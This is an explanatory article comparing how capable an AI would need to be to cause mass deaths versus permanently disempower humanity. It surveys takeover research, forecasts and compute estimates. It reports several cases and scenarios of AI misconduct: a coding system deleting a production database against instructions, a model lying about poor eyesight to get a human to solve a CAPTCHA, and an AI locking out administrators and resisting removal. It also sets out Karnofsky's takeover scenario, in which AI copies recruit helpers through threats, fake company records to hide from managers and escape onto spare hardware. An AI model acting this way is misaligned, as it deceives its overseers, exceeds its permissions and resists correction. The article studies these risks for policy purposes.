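# How capable an AI must be to cause mass deaths, and how capable to end human control for good

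## What the outcomes are and what a capability floor means

Artificial intelligence (AI) could harm people on very different scales, and researchers disagree about how capable a system would have to be to do each kind of harm. In one hypothetical case, an AI system helps to start an epidemic that kills twenty million people, and engineers then trace the computers it runs on and switch them off. The survivors rebuild and decide, through their governments, whether anyone may build such a system again. In another, an AI system runs the armies, factories and banks, possibly without having killed anyone, and no person or government will ever be able to remove it.

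The *capability floor* of a harm is the lowest level of AI ability at which that harm becomes feasible, given what the AI has access to and how well the world can defend itself. An AI would need to succeed only once to cause an epidemic, but to rule permanently it would have to keep defeating everyone who wants it gone for as long as there are people. Some writers conclude that lasting control has a much higher floor, and that only AI better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks could reach it. Others think AI of about human ability would be enough, or that people might give control away without an AI having to take it.

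### Four outcomes

Mass-casualty harm, such as the epidemic, kills very many people but leaves survivors who can rebuild and govern themselves. A long failure of infrastructure is the loss of electricity, transport, water or communications for months or years, and it may kill few people in its first days. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) point out in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that the danger grows as societies depend more on computers. Power generation, transport and food production could once run without computers but increasingly cannot. If the computers stop, a society may lose its food, heating and medicine at the same time, while dams and stores of spent nuclear fuel go without the maintenance that keeps them safe. Turchin and Denkenberger think famine and the collapse of technological civilisation could follow.

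Whether people can recover matters as much as how many die. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one leaves people with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild. Recovery in their sense does not require bringing back today's institutions or technology. Even if a society is still in ruins at some chosen date, calling its collapse permanent requires a reason why rebuilding would stay impossible.

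Extinction is the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its own future and has no realistic way to regain it. People who let software run their power grid but could still vote to replace it are not disempowered, because they can still decide what runs it.

Disempowerment can happen without extinction. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody has to die, but humanity has a say in almost nothing that happens afterwards. Bales grants that some readers would not call this disempowerment, since people still run a flourishing society. Disempowerment is harder to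 dispute if an AI governs the Earth itself and nobody can remove it, and in that case too the population may be large and comfortable.

Extinction can also happen without any AI holding power. Suppose an AI system releases several pathogens and everyone dies, and a few weeks later the power stations fail and the system stops as well. Writers differ on whether this counts as disempowerment. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, which makes sense because dead people have no influence. Bales distinguishes the two and notes an odd case of extinction without disempowerment: people might leave behind a plan that AI systems carry out after the last human has died, so that humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. On Dung's usage, an argument that AI could kill everyone is already an argument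 that it could disempower humanity, even without any reason to think that an AI could hold on to power.

Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation between disasters and permanent outcomes into a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and let E be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment. Let Q be the chance that humanity avoids all three once C has happened. Then

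P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

They supply no numbers. As an illustration, if the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome afterwards were 95 per cent, the first term would be 0.5 per cent. The floor for mass-casualty harm is relevant to P(C), but it has little bearing on Q and none on the last term, which covers a slide into disempowerment without a catastrophe first.

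### Three senses of disempowerment

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and asks whether people would lose theirs as a result. That does not automatically follow, because "power" has two meanings. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, while power *to* is the ability to do a wide range of things. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power to do things, and so do the patients.

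From these Bales derives three ways in which people could be worse off:

- **Domination** is illegitimate power over people. Legitimate power does not count: a good basketball coach decides how the team trains, with the team's consent and for its benefit.
- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter and social ties.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The Milky Way case is disenfranchisement without incapacitation.

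The three outcomes probably do not share a capability floor, and domination may also have a ceiling. An AI must be capable enough to command people, but one that does every job better than they do and faces no threat from them gains little by commanding them. Bales calls the range in between a "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. Incapacitation does not depend on such a zone, because an AI could take the land, energy and materials people live on without commanding anyone. How much it took would depend on its goals. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might try to take everything, while one whose goal is to assess a single stock trade in the next minute would need little.

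Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. This supports a high capability floor, but only for the route the paper examines, in which AI systems actively seize power. Bales sets aside the possibility that many modestly capable systems might together produce the same result without any of them aiming at it.

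A looser definition of control lowers the capability floor a lot. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it. For example, a town that can no longer get food reliably has lost some control, whatever the cause. Chin and colleagues accept that AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every respect) can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has long existed. They also treat control as having degrees and levels, so people can lose control in one area without losing it over the decisions that matter most. The claim that "AI could cause people to lose control" is therefore of little use for comparing capability floors unless it specifies how much control,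 over what, and whether people could get it back.

### What a floor depends on

An AI needs some way to act, and the same model can be harmless with one interface and dangerous with another. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of an AI with read-only access to a database, which cannot alter the records however capable it is but may still mislead people who read its output. Access can also substitute for ability. A person authorized to launch a nuclear-armed country's missiles could start a world war with ordinary intelligence, and an AI with the same authority would need no more. The capability floor for mass deaths therefore falls when governments and companies connect AI to weapons or power grids, even if the AI itself does not improve.

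The capability floor also depends on society's defences. The faster health services can detect an outbreak and make vaccines, the more skilled an AI must be at designing pathogens before it poses a major threat. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accounts for this in its method for judging misuse (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work people do). Its capability thresholds mark where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools that person already has. Google DeepMind expects the thresholds to change as society adapts. A company takes extra precautions when a model reaches such a threshold, and a cautious company would set it below the floor. Companies base these thresholds on capability partly because it is easier to measure than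 risk; *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as a key risk factor and an imperfect proxy for risk.

The capability in question may belong to a single system or to many copies of it, since a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply counting copies, because each one needs computing power, energy and permissions, the copies may coordinate badly, and a flaw in one is likely to be a flaw in all. Bales adds that systems that are each superhuman at something different might cooperate to take power. The capability may also belong to people and AI in combination. For example, a terrorist with a helpful model may be able to do what neither could do alone. DeepMind's thresholds measure this combined capability.

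"Human-level AI could take over the world" can mean that one machine with the abilities of a clever person could do it, or that a million copies working day and night with willing human allies could. Evidence against the first claim is not evidence against the second.

### Where the distinction came from

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field its standard term for the upper end. An AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technology and other advantages would let it achieve "complete world domination". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) adopted the term and treated gaining the advantage as one step and using it to cause a catastrophe, such as extinction, as a later step. The model assumes, without endorsing the assumption, that the existence of an AI able to dominate humanity is not in itself a catastrophe. However, the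 model covers only harm from a superintelligence that is already in a position to rule.

Kaj Sotala objected in a book chapter that requiring a decisive strategic advantage asks for too much. An AI could destroy all or most of humanity in an attack that also destroyed the AI. This would be a catastrophe, but because the AI never dominated the world, it need not have had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition. Sotala therefore added a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. "Catastrophic" here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI might reach this threshold through a single crucial capability, such as hacking or biological warfare, without being superhuman at everything.

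The two terms are useful but coarse. A major strategic advantage covers both ten million deaths and eight billion, so it does not separate a disaster that people survive from extinction. In Sotala's own example, an AI wipes out humanity without being able to rule it, so extinction need not have a higher capability floor than ruling humanity. Neither definition mentions time. An AI that conquered the world and lost it a year later would have had a decisive strategic advantage without permanently disempowering humanity.

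Turchin and Denkenberger sorted several dozen catastrophe scenarios by the power of the AI involved, and argue that different catastrophes dominate at different levels. The lowest level is narrow AI, which may be superhuman in one domain and useless elsewhere. Its typical disasters are accidents in critical infrastructure, dangerous biotechnology and swarms of armed drones. The next level is "young" AI, which is slightly more capable than humans and can improve itself, but is still at risk from its owners and from rival systems. It might kill people to gain power, or stage a catastrophe so that its operators release it. "Mature" AI has already taken over the world, and the danger is what it does afterwards, such as using all available resources for a goal that nobody would have chosen.

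Even at the lowest level, the harm depends heavily on which systems are reached and how many. Turchin and Denkenberger judge that malicious software containing some narrow AI would not cause extinction if it struck only one kind of target. Extinction would take many such programs at once, or one that could infect almost every computer. But a virus would not have to reach many nuclear control systems to cause a global catastrophe.

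Their table does not divide as neatly as the summary suggests, because it also lists a decisive strategic advantage at the level of narrow AI. One example is the secret service of a nuclear superpower. Narrow AI might help it make far better use of the armed forces, intelligence and money the superpower already has. In that case people would dominate, using AI as a tool. Turchin and Denkenberger expect this kind of advantage to be less overwhelming than a superintelligence's, and possibly to require a war. The scheme also assumes one main path, from narrow tools through self-improvement to world power. A general-purpose model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at long-range planning does not fit well into any of its stages.

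### Severity and persistence

A more recent way of sorting the outcomes leaves out the AI's level of ability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* for policymakers who had no workable definition of "loss of control". They place events on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

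This gives three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* causes some damage and is easy to contain, as when a coding system deleted a company's production database against instructions. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI locks human administrators out of critical systems and resists removal. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, people take the systems offline, and recovery is slow. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, and extinction is the main example.

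To see which degree other writers had in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. Eight of those were bounded and four ended in extinction. Deviation becomes bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, a threshold from a 2011 United States risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. The scale is logarithmic, and its top, $550 trillion, is nearly 400,000 times that threshold.

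The idea of two axes is better than the chart, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore scores the same on both, and the chart cannot show a harm that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have helped it pass the filter. They left human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature".

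*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) restates the three degrees as combinations of severity and persistence: low severity with low persistence, high severity with low persistence, and high severity with high persistence. This leaves out low severity with high persistence, which would include a prosperous population under an AI government that it can never remove, at least if severity means deaths and economic damage.

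Stix and colleagues report no agreement on how capable an AI must be. Some of the definitions they collected involve AI more intelligent than humans and some involve superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Researchers have not settled which capabilities an AI would need to cause even a bounded loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to work on access instead: where an institution deploys an AI system, what tools and resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do with them.

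## The view that only lasting control needs broadly superhuman AI

On this view, an AI needs far more capability to end human control for good than to cause mass deaths, because it can cause mass deaths by succeeding once but must keep overcoming opposition to stay in control. An AI system that starts an epidemic may be poor at everything except biology, and deleting it the next day would not help the victims.

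A destroyer also chooses where to fight. It needs to find one weakness, and it can ignore every field in which people are better than it is. When an AI tries to rule, its opponents make that choice. If it defends its computers perfectly but believes whatever its human staff tell it, they will lie to it. If it understands people but not power stations, they will cut off its electricity. When one method fails they will try another, having learned something from the failure. People who hold this view therefore think that lasting control requires AI better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, while mass killing does not. (Killing every last person is a separate problem, which researchers at RAND have studied.)

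A long infrastructure failure lies somewhere in between, because people repair things. Suppose each cyberattack on a power grid keeps it down for a week. To keep the lights off for a year, the attacker must succeed 52 times in a row against engineers who change the system after every attack. Even with a 90 per cent chance of success each time, its chance of succeeding all 52 times is only 0.4 per cent. But an attacker that destroys equipment which takes a year to replace needs to succeed only once. The minimum capability an AI needs therefore depends on whether the damage lasts by itself or the attacker has to keep renewing it.

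Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the difference from the human side. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas an AI seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. Those people would be working against the AI too, and Carlsmith lists a good many things that could go wrong for it:

- An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best organisations, which will have the best technology and probably AI systems of their own.
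- Factories and laboratories are hard to hide.
- A plant that makes advanced computer chips costs billions of dollars, and some experiments cannot go faster than the physical world allows.
- Skill at hacking counts only in relation to the defences of the day, which will also have improved.

Despite these obstacles, Carlsmith thinks a group of AI systems might together disempower humanity without being broadly superhuman. The systems in the report need only beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy.

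In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale tries to define Bostrom's term for world-dominating superiority precisely enough to test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage, on this definition, if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued to advance, and if it might plausibly choose to do so. A weapon that kills millions does not meet the definition unless it also stops the survivors from catching up, since they may retaliate or steal the secret behind it.

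The early Cold War is the nearest historical case. For some years the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Some senior American officers wanted a preventive war, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of deaths it would cause, and Soviet bombers and missiles later ended the opportunity. The United States could have destroyed cities throughout this period, yet it never gained lasting control of the world. The example is weaker than it looks because the United States chose not to try, and an AI might not share Eisenhower's reluctance to kill so many people.

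### A model of destroying and ruling

Some invented numbers make the contrast clearer. Suppose that each attempt at destruction has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that the attempts are independent, so that one failure does not affect the next attempt. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that a ruler survives each year with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance of lasting 50 years is

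0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%.

A ruler with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the yearly risk stays fixed, however small it is, even a very strong ruler will eventually fall. On the same assumptions, a clumsy destroyer that can keep trying will probably succeed.

Both assumptions favour the view, though. Attempts at destruction are unlikely to be independent, since people investigate a failed attack and fix the weakness it exploited. If every failure halved the chance of the next attempt, the chance of any attempt ever succeeding would be only about 2 per cent, however many were made. The attempts might also all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a certain kind of pathogen is possible, and if it is not, every attempt would fail.

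The assumption about the ruler is even more doubtful, because a ruler can use its power to become safer. Let the risk of overthrow be 10 per cent in the first year and halve every year after that. The chance of lasting for ever is then

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 81%.

Nearly all the danger falls in the first five years, which the ruler has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving. Early growth may therefore matter more than initial superiority. A ruler that starts with a 50 per cent yearly risk of overthrow and halves it each year has a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. A ruler that starts far stronger, with a yearly risk of 1 per cent that never falls, has less than a 29 per cent chance of lasting even 124 years.

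A ruler can last for ever only if its yearly risk of losing power shrinks quickly. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first year, half the first year's risk in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The ruler is then certain to lose power eventually, because the yearly risks add up without limit. But it still has about a 24 per cent chance of lasting a million years, which would hardly differ from for ever to the people living under it.

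The argument depends on whether the risk would fall like this. A ruler could disarm its opponents, watch them closely and make many copies of itself. If it also met pimpale's condition and stopped everyone else's technology from advancing, its lead would grow every year. But a ruler that missed one hidden laboratory might face a rival AI in the tenth year that was stronger than anything it had met in the first.

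Defenders of this view can reply that an AI that grows this way becomes broadly superhuman, so lasting control does require such an AI. That is a fair reply if the AI makes its control more secure by becoming more capable. But if it does so by taking away everyone else's weapons and computers, it may never need to be superhuman at most things. Even if lasting control does require a broadly superhuman AI, the AI that begins the takeover could be much weaker than the one that completes it, and the beginning is when people still have a chance to stop it. If large numbers of AI systems of about human ability could get through those first few years, the minimum capability needed to start a permanent takeover would be much lower than defenders of this view think.

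### Baum's seven characteristics

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) considered what an AI would need for a takeover, taking six abilities from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and adding dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic. Baum then checked the large language models of the time (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) for these characteristics.

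| Characteristic | What it means | Language models, as Baum judged them in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own abilities by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code | Some self-improvement in narrow areas such as coding; human research and heavy spending drove most progress |
| Strategizing | Planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents | A major weakness |
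| Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Real promise, limited by a tendency to make things up |
| Hacking | Breaking into computer systems for its own purposes | Useful to human hackers, but unable to run operations alone |
| Technology research | Leading the invention of new technology, such as weapons | Helpful to human scientists, with frequent errors |
| Economic productivity | Earning money, or automating so much that people become unnecessary | Useful to workers, though the companies were losing money |
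| Dangerous goals | Pursuing aims that would lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unclear |

Baum combined these in a simple formula:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that an AI is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities, C1 to C6. P_K is the probability that an AI with that ability would cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals, C7. Baum put no numbers into the formula but judged P_T to be low, perhaps very low, mainly because of weak planning. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for a sentence that would still make sense with its words reversed. It offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". Manipulation looked more worrying. In a well-known test, a model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out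 robots.

These judgements are now dated, as is Baum's picture of hacking and research, in which models were only tools in people's hands. One measure of models' progress in planning is the length of the software tasks they can finish, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks any model on the benchmark completed with 80 per cent success took an expert about an hour and a half. Experts expected that to more than double by the end of the year, and METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model less than three weeks after the April date. However, finishing long software tasks is weaker evidence of strategizing in Baum's sense, which means planning against intelligent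 opposition, because the tasks involve no opponent.

Baum also wrote that language models doing most of the leading research on language models would be more alarming than anything visible in 2024. Baum recommended watching all seven characteristics for warning signs and responding before a takeover becomes possible, for example by halting research until the danger has passed.

The list fits the idea that mass deaths and lasting control require different minimum levels of ability. An AI might need only hacking or only technology research to cause mass deaths, but it would seem to need most of the listed abilities at once to take lasting control. Baum warns, however, that the characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient, and notes that they can support one another. An AI that is mediocre at hacking might talk an employee into giving it a password, or make enough money to hire hackers.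 The more easily one ability can replace another, the less an AI needs to be superhuman at all of them. General-purpose models also tend to improve at many things together, so AI could reach both levels within a few years of each other, or less, even if the levels are far apart.

### Separate estimates for separate outcomes

Several forecasts assign one probability to great damage and another to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith's report breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column below shows the running product.

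| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some powerful tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
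| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent without saying which premises had changed. The original estimate could range from about 1 per cent, with optimistic values for each premise, to about 40 per cent, with pessimistic ones.

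The important step here is from the fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage, to the fifth, the end of human control. Carlsmith thinks the difference between them is very big, and expects that people might contain some serious failures and then tighten the rules. Carlsmith still gives the step a probability of 40 per cent, which is high for so large a step, because a world that had already let things get that bad would be in a dire position. A trillion dollars is also less damage than it sounds. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and an estimate that Carlsmith cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. An AI could do that much damage by theft and sabotage without killing anyone, so the fourth premise does not correspond to mass-casualty harm.

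In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about the near future) forecast deaths directly. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the medians that Rose Hadshar and the organisers reported for the superforecasters and for the 30 or so experts who specialised in AI.

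| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about six times as likely as extinction, and the experts thought it was about four times as likely. The forecasters' reasons for thinking extinction less likely included the difficulty of the logistics and the millions of people in remote places, whom an AI would gain little by killing. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

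The ratio is much larger for the early dates. For 2030 it is 100 to 1 among the superforecasters and about 18 to 1 among the experts. This pattern fits the view that extinction needs more capable AI, since AI should be more capable later in the century. But it is weak evidence, because people are not good at telling a one-in-a-million chance from one in a hundred thousand.

It is hard to say which group to believe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely changed either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked both groups' forecasts on 38 short-term questions and found them about equally accurate by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

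A newer survey from May and June 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also covers a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. Experts also estimated the chance of AI killing more than 10 per cent of humanity under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. If AI was only a capable assistant by then, they estimated 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, they estimated 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100.

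These surveys are evidence about how far apart small disasters, large disasters and extinction are, but none of them asked about AI ruling over a living population. Only Carlsmith's estimate covers loss of control.

### Why a lower probability does not prove a higher floor

These numbers don't show which outcome needs a more capable AI. Almost any event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive also kills more than a tenth of humanity, so extinction could hardly have come out as the more likely of the two, however capable an AI it required.

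The chance of a harm also depends on whether anyone wants it, how often they try and how well others defend against it. Pilots land airliners in storms far more often than they crash them on purpose, though landing in a storm takes far more skill. Similarly, AI systems able to kill everyone might exist for decades without one ever having a reason to do it. Two harms could have the same capability floor, which AI has a 50 per cent chance of reaching. If one harm would then follow 10 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, forecasters should give them probabilities of 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent, even though both require the same capability. Carlsmith's 40 per cent doesn't isolate capability either, since the other 60 per cent includes worlds in which the AI was capable enough and people caught it in time.

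Forecasts for each outcome at several fixed levels of AI ability would be real evidence for separate floors if the chance of mass deaths rose at a low level and the chance of permanent disempowerment stayed near zero until a much higher one. The 2026 survey partly provides this with its slow and rapid scenarios. Experts saw some risk of mass deaths even in the slow scenario, which might suggest a fairly low floor for that outcome. But the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, and a forecaster who gave 2 per cent for the whole century may have been thinking of much better systems in the 2080s. The tournament's organisers asked a similar question about extinction in a follow-up survey. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate for 2100 from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent.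 Capability matters a good deal to both groups, but two estimates from each group are too few to show where a floor is.

### Two very different reasons to expect a high floor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, expect companies to build superintelligence and expect it to kill everyone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, their colleagues Barnett and Scher (2025) describe different harms arriving at different stages. They list misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, as a separate danger, and warn that companies could greatly increase it by openly releasing highly capable models. In their view, the worst dangers come when AI substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities. If nobody can control such AI, they expect it to disempower humanity and think extinction would probably follow.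 They estimate that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s.

A high capability threshold for takeover is no reassurance if AI is about to reach it. Yudkowsky has long thought that an AI able to improve itself might go from modest ability to superintelligence in days or even hours, which would leave no time to react in between. In 2023, as Baum recounts, Yudkowsky held that anything more advanced than GPT-4 would carry an unacceptable risk of takeover, and proposed a worldwide moratorium that governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Baum thought the models of the time were too far from being capable of takeover to justify a policy that could itself lead to nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be what defeats humanity, but this does not commit them to the claim that nothing weaker could. Their opponents most often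 attack that claim.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the capability threshold to be high because they doubt that intelligence alone gives anyone much power. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming like a rival species. They argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, and that the idea of superintelligence does not hold up once a system's capability is distinguished from its power. In their view, people can keep a capable system weak by monitoring it, limiting its permissions and building in automatic cut-offs.

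In a more recent paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) allow for very capable AI. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They want societies to become more resilient, and treat alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) as only one defence among many. Barnett and Scher, by contrast, want the world to build the means to halt AI development and eventually to use them.

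Carlsmith's report contains some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, although Carlsmith is much more worried than they are. Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People gained power over other species by combining intelligence with culture and technology built up over many generations.

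However, the same argument can also lower the minimum capability required, because an AI with enough access to powerful tools would need less ability of its own. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could invent tools, and that doing this better than people is a large part of what would make them formidable. Slow-moving human organisations protect people only while an AI has to work through them, and companies that automate their factories, laboratories and offices are removing that protection.

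## The view that AI of roughly human ability could take control for good

People who think AI of roughly human ability could take permanent control argue that AI systems might win because there are so many of them, because they are superb at the few things a takeover requires, or because they work for people who already hold power. In each case, no single system would have to be better than people at nearly everything. Similarly, human conquerors have not usually been cleverer than the people they conquered, but had more soldiers, a better weapon, or allies on the other side.

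### A very large number of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the argument from numbers in 2022. He starts with an AI system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He assumes that such systems would cooperate to overthrow humanity and asks whether they could win.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it afterwards, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run a great many copies of it. For the amounts, Karnofsky used a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the needs of such an AI partly by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If training takes 10^30 FLOP and one copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second, the training budget would pay for

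10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

of running time. That is about 300 million copies for a year each, or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

These copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, until there were billions of them. They would also need computers that people could not switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human helpers with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have the helpers rent servers in their own names. Or they could use the data centre of the company that made them as their base, and fake its records so that managers thought work was continuing as normal. From a safe base they could develop weapons and build robots until they could defeat the rest of the world. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet, attacking civilisation over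 the internet.

Keeping the number of AI systems small might not help much, because an escaped copy could spread to the computers this left unused around the world. Sotala describes a similar danger in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a "hardware overhang", in which computers improve faster than the software for general intelligence. By the time someone writes that software, there is enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AIs.

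Karnofsky's inputs all date from 2022 or earlier. His training figure of 10^30 FLOP corresponds to human-level AI arriving around 2036, and Cotra's central estimates would give even more copies at a later date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1/2,000 as much. If a run of that size produced a human-level system, Karnofsky's calculation would give about 160,000 copies running for a year.

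The estimate of how much computing it takes to run an AI worker also needs updating. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce one token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its central figures imply that the model needs about 2.7 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day. At 300 billion FLOP per token, a day's work takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, so the computing used to train Grok 4 could run about 1.7 million AI workers every day for a year. The true number is probably lower, because chips often run well below their full speed when serving a model.

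Epoch AI's own count leaves out training and starts from the chips OpenAI had for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimated that OpenAI's models could produce 19 trillion tokens a day, based on what those chips could do and data on ChatGPT use. If a worker's day equals 240,000 tokens, which is roughly the speed of human thought, that output equals 80 million workers. If a worker's day is instead measured by the tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people a known time, the result is 2.4 to 24 million workers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a similar estimate for expert AI researchers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

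| Estimate | Computing available | Cost of one worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's original | A training run of 10^30 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP per second | 300 million for a year |
| The same, with the largest known run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP per second | 160,000 for a year |
| The largest known run and GPT-5's running cost | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | About 8 × 10^17 FLOP per working day | 1.7 million for a year |
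| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | About 2.7 million tokens per working day | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Chan and colleagues | About 10^13 tokens a day at OpenAI | 500,000 tokens per working day | 20 million (2 to 200 million) |

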